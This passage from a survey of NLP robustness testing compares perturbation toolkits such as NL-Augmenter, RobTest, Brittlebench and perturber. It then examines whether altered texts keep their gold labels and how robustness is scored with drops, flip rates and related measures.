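Robustness Gym takes its transformations from existing libraries. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collected new ones through a workshop whose participants submitted code instead of papers and became co-authors if the reviewers accepted their code. More than 100 researchers produced 117 transformations and 23 filters.

The argument for this approach is that no small team knows all the ways people vary their language. The catalogue includes typing errors for Indian languages, a gender swap for German, accent removal, and a transformation that rewrites sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

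Each transformation is a short piece of Python code in a fixed format. It lists the tasks and languages it suits and contains a function that takes a sentence and returns one or more altered versions. For example, ReplaceFinancialAmount changes sums of money. Its keywords include a warning that the meaning may change, and such a change would matter when answering a question about a price but probably not when classifying a news story by topic.

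A filter checks whether a text meets a condition, such as containing a number or exceeding a certain length. The texts in a test set that meet the condition form a subpopulation.

The quality of a pooled collection is uneven. Dhole and colleagues accept transformations that keep the meaning only approximately, and much of the labelling depends on the contributors' own judgement. When the contributors tried their transformations on four models, the tasks named in the labels did not reliably match the tasks on which scores fell.

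A small drop in score can also be misleading, because a transformation that changes few texts can hardly lower the score. Dhole and colleagues report the share of sentences that each transformation changed. In one group, it was only about 1% for short film reviews, and scores did not fall at all. TextFlint avoids this problem by saving only the altered items with their originals.

### Setting the kind and strength of a change

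A tester with more transformations still has to decide which ones to use and how strongly to apply them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* that testers often pick an attack by intuition and end up with one uninformative score. Their toolkit, RobTest, instead tests eight kinds of change, which they call dimensions and illustrate with the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

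| Dimension | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Typo | "sweet and" becomes "swet adn" |
| Glyph | "smart" becomes "ŝmârt" |
| Phonetic | "watch" becomes "wotch" |
| Synonym | "playful" becomes "naughty" |
| Contextual | "comedy" becomes "teleplay" |
| Inflection | "watch" becomes "watched" |
| Syntax | The sentence becomes "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy" |
| Distraction | "True is not False." follows the sentence |

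Chen and colleagues mark each dimension as typical of ordinary users, malicious users or both. They attribute synonyms to ordinary users, distractions to malicious users, and misspellings to both. Someone testing a hate-speech filter might give more weight to the malicious users' methods, while someone testing a shop's review classifier might care mostly about ordinary errors.

RobTest can make each kind of change with different amounts of information about the model. The simplest method applies fixed rules without using the model, like a TextFlint transformation. RobTest can also use the model's confidence scores to find the most important words, as TextFooler does, or its internal gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

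The tester also sets the degree of perturbation, which is how much of the text changes. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 items from each test set and generated at least 100 altered versions of each item at every degree. In one set of results, average accuracy was 95.3% on the original texts, and rule-based changes lowered it to 90.1% at degree 0.05 and 54.4% at degree 0.6. Testing at several degrees shows whether a model fails at the first misspelling or only when the text is nearly unreadable.

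Chen and colleagues also use the degree in place of a filter. A filter like TextFlint's may discard a misspelt sentence because it looks unnatural, even though real users write such sentences. RobTest keeps the sentence and gives more weight to results at low degrees, on the assumption that small changes are less likely to spoil a text. That assumption doesn't always hold. In the synonym example, replacing only "playful" with "naughty" gives a rather different description of the film.

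### Altering the prompt

The toolkits described so far were developed for models trained for a single task. A sentiment classifier, for example, receives a review and returns a label. A general language model receives a prompt, which might contain an instruction, worked examples, the review and a list of permitted answers. Zhang and colleagues note that robustness therefore has to cover the quality of the task description and examples, as well as the length of the prompt.

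PromptBench was an early toolkit for this setting. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated 4,788 altered prompts by changing characters, words, sentences or the overall phrasing, and used them on 8 tasks and 13 datasets. For example, "Classify the review as positive or negative" might become "Clasify the reveiw as positive or negative", while the reviews stayed the same.

Altering an instruction, for example by misspelling a word, can affect more results than altering a single review, because the same instruction accompanies every item in the test set. Testers therefore need many different instructions to draw a general conclusion, however many reviews they have.

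*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists four types of prompt in PromptBench: task-oriented prompts, which describe the job; role-oriented prompts, which give the model a part to play, such as a film critic; few-shot prompts, which include worked examples; and zero-shot prompts, which include none. In their comparison of tools, Romanou and colleagues list PromptBench as changing instructions but not the wording of test items.

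PromptBench is now also the name of a broader library. *PromptBench* (2023) describes software that alters prompts, compares prompting techniques, and runs dynamic evaluation, which tests models on tasks such as linear equations and logic problems.

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised their paper in October. It extends the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program that runs public test sets on language models and underlies Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. Brittlebench alters the prompts, and the harness handles the rest of the test. Testers can therefore use familiar test sets and their gold labels without converting them to a new format. The changes fall into four groups:

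- Changes to words include typing errors, extra spaces, and splitting or merging words.
- Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Added context can be a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the grammar or the wording as a whole.

Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to six multiple-choice test sets, one coding test set and one set of mathematical word problems. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which makes results on them harder to interpret. A language model may tidy up a question in ways that could make it easier than the original.

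Padding is a realistic test for prompts, because people often paste them from other documents with stray spaces and quotation marks. It would have been an odd test for TextFlint, because a few blank lines around a restaurant review seem too trivial to matter.

Unlike CheckList and TextFlint, Brittlebench has no tests that change the correct answer. All its changes preserve the question's meaning, so a model that had memorised the answer to a well-known question could do well on every version. Brittlebench does not test whether the model would change its answer when a different number or an added "not" required it.

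### Supplying only the alterations

In October 2026, IBM released a narrower tool, described in *perturber* (Tran, 2026). It applies one alteration to one text and returns the result, but does not run the model under test or calculate a score. The tester supplies the text, the name of the alteration, any settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices).

The catalogue has 68 entries in 11 families. One entry returns the text unchanged as a baseline. Many of the others, such as typing errors and synonyms, are familiar from older toolkits, but some reflect newer uses of language models. For example, developers can use a format called JSON Schema to specify which fields a model's output must contain. One entry reorders these fields without changing which outputs are acceptable. The order can matter because it may determine whether the model writes its answer before or after its reasoning.

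Testers who want several changes from perturber make several calls, and the order affects the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". TextFlint's pipelines also apply changes in sequence, but perturber's users have to code the sequence themselves.

With the same text, settings and seed, perturber's rule-based alterations should always give the same result. Tran ran 63 of them 20 times with each of five seeds and found no differences. He also compared the outputs of the Python library and the network service 378 times, and they were identical. Another 16 alterations, such as paraphrasing, use a language model and may give different results each time. The total of 79 probably includes ten optional alterations that run Brittlebench's own code and one that IBM left out of the public release for licensing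 reasons.

Tran's main argument for a separate tool is that researchers keep rewriting the same alterations. Two papers may both report a drop under "typos" but have made different edits, so a reader cannot tell whether the models or the edits account for the difference. The older toolkits show how easily this happens:

- CheckList's typing-error test swaps one character with its neighbour.
- TextFlint's Typos can also replace, insert or delete letters.
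- RobTest can also repeat a character.
- perturber itself has one alteration for simple typing errors and another that imitates common human mistakes, including phonetic spellings and missed spaces.

A model that loses two points under CheckList's version of a test is not necessarily more robust than one that loses nine under TextFlint's. A shared definition would remove that source of uncertainty if researchers also reported the toolkit version, settings and seed. The figures would still not be fully comparable, because papers also differ in their test sets, instructions and scoring rules.

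Tran's claim that no existing tool supplies alterations on their own in this way is only partly convincing. TextFlint can write altered texts without a model and uses a fixed seed by default, and NL-Augmenter's code format also includes a seed. Beyond this, perturber adds a seed for every call and gives the same output from Python, the command line and a network service. These additions are useful, but perturber's value as a standard depends on how many other researchers adopt it.

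### The toolkits compared

The table describes the toolkits as their developers published them. A year of publication does not show whether anyone still maintains the code.

| Toolkit | What it alters | Is the model under test consulted? | Who supplies the label | Languages | Latest dated sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Existing texts; also creates new ones from templates | No | The tester; some tests need no label | English | Published 2020 |
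| TextAttack | Existing texts | Yes | The original test set | English | Published 2020 |
| Robustness Gym | Existing texts; also selects items and adds test sets | Only in attacks | The original or added test set | English | Published 2021 |
| TextFlint | Existing texts; also selects items | Only in attacks | The original test set or the transformation | English and Chinese | Last code change September 2022 |
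| NL-Augmenter | Existing texts; also selects items | No | The original test set | Mostly English, with many others | Published 2021 |
| RobTest | Existing texts | Optional | The original test set | English | Published 2023 |
| PromptBench | Instructions in prompts | Yes, in attacks | The original test set | Mainly English | Published 2023 |
| Brittlebench | Test questions and the text around them | No | The original test set | English | Paper revised October 2026 |
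| perturber | Any text or JSON Schema | No | The tester's own test set | Mainly English | Released October 2026 |

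## Does an altered text keep its meaning and its correct answer?

Suppose a program alters 100 restaurant reviews and ten of them end up with the wrong gold label, for instance because a compliment has become a complaint but the label is still "positive". A perfect model classifies all the original and altered reviews correctly, but the scoring program counts ten errors because it compares the model's answers with the gold labels. The model's score falls from 100% on the originals to 90% on the altered reviews.

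The false drop is smaller for an imperfect model. Suppose a task has two possible answers and a model is right about 90% of reviews, altered or not. It gets 81 of the 90 correctly labelled reviews right. On the ten mislabelled ones, it is marked correct only when it makes a mistake, which happens once on average. It therefore scores 82%, a drop of eight points. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong labels and *a* is the model's true accuracy, the false drop is *w*(2*a* − 1). A model with 60% accuracy would lose only two points on the same reviews, so the better model would look four times as fragile even though the alterations affected neither.

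Under this formula, wrong labels on 10% of the items can lower an unaffected model's score by at most ten points, so a drop of 30 points would also need another explanation.

Wrong labels can also reward a model for failing to respond to a change in meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" but the label stays positive, a model is marked correct for predicting positive and wrong for predicting negative.

Adversarial attacks make the problem worse because they search for texts that change the model's answer, and reversing the meaning is an easy way to do that. Invalid texts are therefore probably more common among an attack's successes than among all the texts it tries.

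### Three questions about an altered text

Discussions of validity often merge three questions: whether the altered text is grammatical and plausible, whether it means the same as the original, and whether the gold label is still right. The answers can differ, as these examples show.

| Original | Altered version | Task | Well written? | Same meaning? | Gold label still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
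| Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Tatsy burgers, and crsipy fries | Sentiment about the burgers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter was helpful | The waiter was unhelpful | Sentiment analysis | Yes | No | No |
| John lives in Ireland | John doesn't live in Ireland | Named entity recognition | Yes | No | Yes |
| The firm makes cars | The firm makes automobiles | Reading comprehension, with the gold answer "cars" | Yes | Yes | No |

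The last example keeps its meaning, but its label is no longer correct, because the model has to mark the answer in the passage and the word "cars" is no longer there.

For a robustness score, the third question matters most. The other two became prominent partly because early work on validity was about attacks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues classified attacks by the constraints they place on altered texts in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). A later paper, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), summarises the four constraints:

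- Semantics: the sentence keeps its meaning.
- Grammaticality: the change introduces no grammatical errors.
- Overlap: the two texts stay similar at the level of characters.
- Non-suspicion: nothing looks out of place, as a Shakespearean synonym would in a modern academic paper.

Some of these constraints suit an attacker better than a tester. An attacker wants good grammar because a grammar checker could otherwise catch the text, but a test of how a model handles careless typing needs texts with errors. None of the four constraints directly requires the gold label to stay correct. Preserving the meaning usually keeps it correct, but requiring this would rule out the valid sentence about John and allow the invalid one about automobiles.

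### What TextFlint's human raters judged

To check TextFlint's output, Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation and task, about 50,000 texts in all. Three native speakers, recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the texts for plausibility (how natural, logical and appropriate they are) and for grammaticality, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The table shows some of the average ratings before and after alteration.

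| Transformation | Task | Plausibility | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConcatSent | Named entity recognition | 4.14 → 3.54 | 3.84 → 3.81 |
| SwapLonger | Named entity recognition | 3.73 → 3.66 | 3.77 → 3.54 |
| CrossCategory | Named entity recognition | 3.48 → 3.44 | 3.41 → 3.32 |
| DoubleDenial | Sentiment analysis | 3.26 → 3.37 | 3.59 → 3.49 |
| InsertClause | Relation extraction | 3.37 → 3.40 | 3.89 → 3.95 |

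Relation extraction means identifying how two things in a text are connected, such as a person and a birthplace. ConcatSent joins several unrelated texts into one. Each sentence is still grammatical, but the sequence makes little sense, so only plausibility fell sharply.

Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Plausibility ratings rose after the change for ten of the 18 task-specific transformations with published before-and-after ratings for these tasks and one other. It is unlikely that so many alterations improved the writing, so random variation in the ratings probably explains much of this. The average plausibility rating of the original texts in the named entity tests also ranged from 3.48 to 4.14 depending on the sample, a larger difference than the fall for ConcatSent.

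Gui and colleagues conclude that the altered texts conform to human language and that the robustness results are therefore persuasive. The ratings support the first claim reasonably well, but the results are persuasive only if the gold labels are also correct, and the raters did not check them.

DoubleDenial turns "I love NLP" into "I don't hate NLP". A rater could reasonably find both sentences plausible, but the second may no longer be positive, since many people would use it to express indifference. Similarly, if CrossCategory changes "Smith won" to "Washington won", the gold label is still "person". The new sentence is good English, but a reader can no longer tell whether the winner is a person or a sports team.

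The ratings can even be misleading about which changes alter the correct answer. Gui and colleagues report that swapping words for antonyms lowered the ratings only slightly, while spelling mistakes and text-recognition errors lowered them more. In sentiment analysis, however, antonyms are much more likely than these errors to change the correct label.

### Can an automatic filter catch a single "not"?

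The five measurements in TextFlint's Validator all assess fluency or closeness to the original. A one-word negation is a hard test for them because it reverses the meaning while changing very little text. It is also realistic, since one of TextFlint's universal transformations adds or removes negations.

One altered version of the sentence "I would recommend this restaurant to anyone who is visiting the city" inserts "not" before "recommend". Another has three typing errors ("wuold", "restuarant" and "visitng"). Three of the measurements can be worked out by hand. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated here on sequences of one to four words.

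| | With "not" | With three typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Words that differ from the original | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Single-character edits | 4 | 5 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment of the review | Now negative | Still positive |

On all three measurements, the version with the wrong label scores as closer to the original than the harmless version does. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would reject the version with typing errors before the one with the negation.

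Perplexity, the Validator's measure of predictability, would probably fail as well. The negated sentence is ordinary English, so GPT-2 should give it a fairly low perplexity and the misspellings a higher one. Sentence similarity, the remaining measurement, has the best chance because it is meant to compare meanings. But the original and negated sentences share their topic and nearly all their words, so a model trained to place related sentences close together may well give them a high similarity score.

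Evidence from human annotators supports these doubts. Chen and colleagues, who developed RobTest, tested filters based on sentence similarity, grammatical errors and perplexity. They sorted altered texts into five levels by each filter's score and compared the levels with people's judgements of validity. If a filter works, the share of valid texts should rise with each level, but it did not rise consistently for any of the three. The degree of perturbation tracked human judgement better, though this was the method they were proposing.

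Measuring the degree of perturbation would not catch the added "not" either, since one extra word is a small change. To catch it, a tester would need a check for changes in meaning, such as a list of negating words or a person reading the text.

### What people found in attacked texts

Human checks also depend on how researchers phrase the question. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* criticises earlier studies for asking judges whether two sentences were similar. Judges might say yes because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. The paper proposes asking whether the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). A change passes if its average rating reaches a minimum set by the researchers. The paper also gives examples in which TextFooler, the synonym attack, violated the rules on meaning and grammar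 in attacks on a BERT model.

Chen and colleagues cite this paper and two from 2021 as showing that many successful attacks rely on invalid texts. One of their own examples begins "I love the way that it took chances", from a positive film review. BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate", and the model's answer changed too. This counted as a successful attack, even though the model's new answer was correct for the altered text.

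For their own human study, they drew 50 altered texts for each kind and degree of change, all of which had changed the model's answer. Three annotators saw the original text, the altered text and the original label, and a majority vote decided whether the altered text was valid. It was valid only if the label still held, the part that determined the label kept its meaning, and the text was easy enough to understand. The table gives the percentage of valid texts for some kinds of change.

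| Kind of change | Degree 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, at most one per word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Typing errors, without that limit | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Grammatical endings, such as "watch" to "watched" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| Sentence structure | – | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

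In most rows, the degree is the share of words changed. For the unlimited typing errors it is the share of characters changed, and for the last row it is a measure of sentence similarity. The same number can therefore represent very different amounts of damage.

Whether an altered text stays valid depends heavily on the kind of change. Even at the lowest degree, most of the successful synonym texts were invalid, while misspelt texts were nearly always valid. TextFlint's ratings gave the opposite impression, because misspellings looked worse than word swaps. Readers can easily work out a misspelt word, but nothing shows them that a correctly spelt word is the wrong one.

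Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues give a bleaker summary, in which an average of only 25.5% of the texts from an attack using suggested words were valid, along with 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typing-error attack. These figures almost exactly match the averages of the four higher degrees in the table, so they seem to include texts in which the attack changed 80% of the words or characters. Because these attacks are heavy, a tester who makes one or two typing errors per sentence should expect far fewer invalid texts.

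Validity looks lower in this study than it would for ordinary transformations, for two reasons. All the texts came from successful attacks, which are more likely to change the meaning. Annotators could also reject a text with a correct label if it was hard to understand or altered the meaning of the words that determine the label. The 20.0% figure therefore does not mean that 80% of the labels were wrong.

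### Two validation studies from 2026

The developers of Brittlebench and perturber both claim that their changes preserve meaning, and both used language models to check. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the judged Brittlebench items kept all the information needed to answer them. For perturber, Tran reports that the language model found the same meaning in 67% of cases on average, counting only the changes he considers suitable for robustness tests.

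| | Brittlebench | perturber |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the judge | Can the altered question still be reliably answered with the same gold answer? | Do the two texts mean the same? |
| Changes behind the figure | Four kinds of change to words | Dozens of changes across many families |
| Texts | Questions from six multiple-choice test sets | Six short texts chosen by hand |
| Pairs judged | 2,400 | 313 |
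| Judge | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Main result | 99.8% preserved | Average of 0.67 |

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check the four changes that seemed most likely to do harm: typing errors, deleting very common words, merging words and splitting words. It judged 100 items for each change in each test set and found five failures. In these, the change had damaged a crucial expression, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" that linked two quantities. According to the paper's main text, GPT-5 judged every kind of change, but the detailed account covers only these four.

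Three experts also judged 35 items for each combination, 840 in all. They agreed with one another 89.2% of the time and with GPT-5 94.0% of the time. Romanou and colleagues present this as support for GPT-5's verdicts, but it also suggests that the experts found more damage than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 rejected only about 0.2% of the items, nearly all of the 6% on which it differed from the experts must be items that it accepted and they rejected.

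On that reasoning, the experts rejected at least 5% of the items. The paper does not give their exact rate, and some rejections may not reflect real failures. For example, the experts' sample could have included deliberately damaged items, which Romanou and colleagues did add to a separate study of paraphrases. A true failure rate of 5% would leave most items valid, but the invalid ones could explain up to five points of the drop in the models' average scores, which was roughly four to nine points under typing errors and deleted words.

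Brittlebench's default settings are another reason to treat its result with caution. They give every word outside equations a 50% chance of a typing error. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 82% of texts were valid when half the words had one wrong character. That study used texts from successful attacks and judged them by a stricter standard, so Brittlebench's figure could plausibly be higher, but 99.8% is surprisingly high for text this badly misspelt.

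For perturber, Tran divides the changes by whether a real user could plausibly make them without altering the meaning. He marks eight as out of scope, mostly because they insert hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. These averaged 0.15, against 0.67 for the rest, which shows that the judge was not simply approving everything. The check also exposed two faults in the software, which Tran corrected.

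The average of 0.67 combines very different results:

- Changes to formatting, padding and conventions such as the style of quotation marks scored 1.00.
- Changes to words scored 0.74.
- Changes to characters, added context and JSON Schemas had low scores.

Tran explains the low scores for added context by noting that a persona or an emotional phrase changes the message. For JSON Schemas, he points to the small number of examples and to a judge that treated structural edits as changes of meaning. These explanations are reasonable, but his account of the character changes is less satisfying. He says the low score is expected because these changes deliberately disturb the text, while a reader still recovers the same meaning. But if the meaning is the same, the judge was wrong to call it different, and its other verdicts deserve less trust.

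### Why the two figures differ so much

Part of the gap arises because Brittlebench checks whether the correct answer stays the same, while perturber checks whether the meaning does. Adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question about the capital of France changes the message slightly but leaves the answer as "Paris", so it passes Brittlebench's test and could fail perturber's. The share of cases in which perturber's judge found a different meaning, 33%, is therefore not an estimate of how often the gold label is wrong.

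Another part of the gap comes from differences in the sets of changes. The Brittlebench figure covers only changes to words, so the fairest comparison is with perturber's score of 0.74 for word changes. This comparison excludes personas and JSON Schemas, but a gap of about 26 percentage points remains. perturber also covers a broader range of word changes, including synonyms and swaps such as "their" for "there", which can change the meaning more easily than a misspelling.

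The texts and the judges differ too. Brittlebench used real test questions, whose answer choices help a reader work out what a damaged question means. perturber's six texts include an ordinary sentence about a fox, which has no gold answer. With so few texts, one unusual sentence can shift the score for a whole family, and Tran says the results show that the method works but are not a validated ranking of individual changes. GPT-5 may also be better than Llama-3.3-70B at understanding damaged text, or more likely to overlook the damage.

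The published results cannot show how much each of these differences contributes, because all of them varied at once between the two studies. A single experiment could separate their effects by giving both judges the same altered items and asking each judge both questions.

### What a model cannot settle as judge

Repeating a model's judgement tests whether it is consistent, but not whether it is correct. Tran collected three verdicts per pair with the model's randomness set to zero, so the three were likely to agree whether they were right or wrong. He also compared the verdicts with edit distance to check that the model was not just approving texts that had hardly changed. This check is useful, but it does not show whether any particular verdict is correct.

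In one of Tran's published examples, the judge appears to have been wrong to decide that a rewrite kept the original meaning. The original question asks for the capital of France, and the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the beginning of the rewrite, so the rest may restore the original request, but a question that starts with "Why did" usually calls for an explanation, so "Paris" is probably no longer the correct answer.

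A judge may also share the habits of the model that produced the text. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write Brittlebench's paraphrases and then to rate them. About 98% of human experts' ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of the paraphrases are probably sound. GPT-4o's rating matched the rounded average of the experts' ratings in 83.3% of cases. It was worse at ranking the paraphrases by quality, with a correlation of 0.447, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so it is a weak tool for finding the few bad ones.

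The most serious limitation, which also applies to human annotators, is that the judge saw the original next to the altered text in the checks on RobTest, Brittlebench and perturber. This can make an altered text seem clearer than it is. Anyone who has just read "greater than" will understand "gre ater th an", but the model under test receives only the damaged version.

A more direct check would be to have people do the task using only the altered text, then compare their answers with the gold labels. None of the four toolkit studies described here did this. Chen and colleagues considered it but rejected it because they wanted annotators to judge the meaning as well as the label. A second group would have to answer the original texts, since people make mistakes on those too. If people's scores fell by three points and a model's by ten, the seven-point difference would be a better estimate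 of the model's own fragility.

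## How is robustness turned into a number?

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, first as written and then with typing errors that don't change the correct answers. Model A gets 90 of the original questions right and 80 of the misspelt ones. Model B gets 70 right and then 66. Model A scores higher on the misspelt questions, but Model B loses fewer correct answers (4 rather than 10), so which model counts as more robust depends on the measure.

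### Drops and altered accuracy

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Model A's accuracy falls ten points and Model B's falls four, so B looks more robust. But this measure can favor weak models, because their accuracy has less room to fall. A model that guesses at random among four choices scores about 25% on any version of the questions, so it shows almost no drop.

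The relative drop shows what share of the original accuracy has gone:

relative drop = 1 − (accuracy on altered texts ÷ accuracy on original texts)

This gives 11.1% for A and 5.7% for B. Zhu and colleagues introduced the measure for altered prompts and called it Performance Drop Rate. They used a relative measure because original scores differ so much between models and datasets that comparing drops in points may not be meaningful. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% is the same ten points as Model A's, but a relative drop of 50%. A negative value means accuracy rose.

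Publications do not always make clear whether a drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points or relative to the original score. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) allows both and gives "a 20% accuracy drop" as an example. For a model that started at 90%, that could mean a new score of 70% (percentage points) or 72% (relative).

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) points out that relative drops can also be misleading when averaged. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a relative drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is one of −700%, so a single large improvement can outweigh several large losses. If the original score is zero and the altered score is not, the relative drop is undefined. Testers who calculate the measure item by item therefore have to leave out every item that the model first got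 wrong and did better on after the alteration. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) avoids most of this difficulty by adding up the correct answers over the whole test set before dividing.

Accuracy on the altered texts matters most when choosing a model for such texts. Model A scores 80% and Model B 66%, so A is the better choice for users who make many typing errors, even though its accuracy drops more. But this figure reflects both general ability and robustness, so it doesn't show how much the typing errors lowered each model's score.

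A drop can also be calculated when answers are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies the relative drop to ROUGE-L, which scores a generated text by the wording it shares with a reference text. It also combines three measures into one risk score, giving 80% of the weight to the difference in meaning between the model's two outputs, 10% to the relative drop and 10% to the number of edited words. The paper presents this as a heuristic, and other weights could change the models' ranking. The formula also ignores the sign of the relative drop, so an improvement raises the risk score as much as an equal decline.

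### Flips that the average hides

If one model loses ten correct answers and another loses thirty but gains twenty, both models' totals fall by ten. To tell them apart, a tester has to compare the results item by item, counting losses (right at first, then wrong) and gains (wrong at first, then right). Suppose Model A has 11 losses and one gain, while Model B has 12 losses and eight gains.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
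|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered texts | Right after alteration ÷ all items | 80% | 66% | A |
| Absolute drop | (Losses − gains) ÷ all items | 10 points | 4 points | B |
| Relative drop | (Losses − gains) ÷ items right at first | 11.1% | 5.7% | B |
| Loss rate | Losses ÷ items right at first | 12.2% | 17.1% | A |
| Flip rate | (Losses + gains) ÷ all items | 12% | 20% | A |

The flip rate measures how often the alteration changed the result in either direction, and the loss rate measures the share of the model's original successes that became failures. Model B does worse on both. Its drop was small only because its gains cancelled two thirds of its losses. The absolute drop can never exceed the flip rate, so a low flip rate guarantees a small drop, but a small drop can also occur when the flip rate is high.

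Gains can occur even though an alteration rarely makes a question easier, because an uncertain model's answer can change from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Ackerman and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It wrongly answered "yes" to the original question, which began with a lowercase letter, but correctly answered "no" when they capitalised the first word and removed the question mark.

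Tran's paper on perturber includes an example of a small drop in accuracy hiding many changed answers. One alteration, tested on 1,172 science questions, swaps easily confused words such as "of" and "off". It lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points, or about ten questions, yet around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, about 30 became wrong and 20 became right. In one case, a model correctly chose wind as the item that is not a form of precipitation, then chose snow when the question began "Which off the following". The models ranked fixed answer choices by probability, so random variation in generated text is unlikely to explain the changes. Tran presents the result as a preview of a larger study and does not report exactly how many answers became wrong or right.

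The average can even rise while a model loses many correct answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) tests models that write formal checks for hardware code. Renaming the variables raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score from 53.9% to 63.7%, but the model failed on 19.5% of the items it had originally got right. Across the 295 items, that works out to 31 correct answers lost and 60 gained.

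Ackerman and colleagues propose a measure that can show both the net change and the total change. It uses Cohen's *h*, a statistic for comparing two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √(altered score) − 2 arcsin √(original score)

They divide *h* by π, so that it runs from −1 to 1. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then gives −0.5 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5, which removes the asymmetry of the relative drop. They calculate this value for each item, then average the values both with and without their signs. If each item has only one altered version and is either right or wrong, a change from right to wrong counts as −1 and a change from wrong to right as +1. The signed average is then the absolute drop with its sign reversed, and the unsigned average is the flip rate. The measure therefore adds information beyond those two only when items have several altered versions or partial scores.

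Some papers define a flip more broadly. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reorder the options in multiple-choice questions and count every question on which the model's chosen option changes, including a switch from one wrong option to another. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) likewise counts an item if any version changes the answer. These definitions need no gold labels, but they give higher rates than counting only changes between right and wrong answers, so the two kinds of rate are not comparable.

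High accuracy also limits the flip rate. As Ok and colleagues note, if a model's answer changes between versions of a question, at least one of its answers must be wrong. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the number of versions multiplied by the average error rate. Across the two versions, Model A's average error rate is 15% and Model B's is 32%, so their limits are 30% and 64%. Model A's flip rate is 40% of its limit and Model B's is 31%, which makes B look more robust again.

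A model can have a low flip rate and still perform badly, because it can be consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks each question in two orders and combines the answers. The method removed about a third of the flips, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions that got the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points.

### Combining several versions

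Testers often make several altered versions of each item. Suppose the 100 questions are also written in capital letters, then with extra spaces, and the two models answer both versions.

| | Original | Typing errors | Capitals | Extra spaces | Right on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 88 | 91 | 74 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | 71 | 69 | 50 |

The worst case over versions can mean either the lowest score on any one version, which is 80 for A and 66 for B, or the number of items that a model gets right on every version, which is 74 for A and 50 for B. The second measure is stricter because a model can fail different items on different versions. By that measure, A loses 16 of its original 90 points and B loses 20 of its 70, so A now has the smaller drop. Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2024), who argue that worst-case performance is more informative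 than an average because it gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* describes two less strict ways to combine results across versions of an item. Average accuracy is the share of versions that the model gets right. Strong accuracy is zero if the model got the original version wrong, and otherwise the share of versions on which it repeats its original answer. If the model gets two of four versions right but the original wrong, the item scores 0.5 on average accuracy and zero on strong accuracy.

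Adversarial attacks have their own measure, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = items the attack defeats ÷ items the model originally got right

If an attack defeats 60 of Model A's 90 correct answers and 42 of Model B's 70, the rates are 67% and 60%. Model B looks more robust by this measure, but Model A still has 30 correct answers under attack, while Model B has 28. The formula printed in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) divides item by item, which would mean dividing by zero wherever the original answer was wrong. Dividing the totals, as above, avoids this.

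The range is the highest score minus the lowest. It shows how far a published score could have moved if the tester had chosen another version. It is 11 points for Model A (91 minus 80) and 5 for Model B (71 minus 66). Papers should state whether the range includes the original version's score. Romanou and colleagues define the range as the gap between the best and worst alterations in a group, but their figures also include the unaltered score. Including it raises the range for Claude Opus 4.5 with added context from 0.97 points to 1.56.

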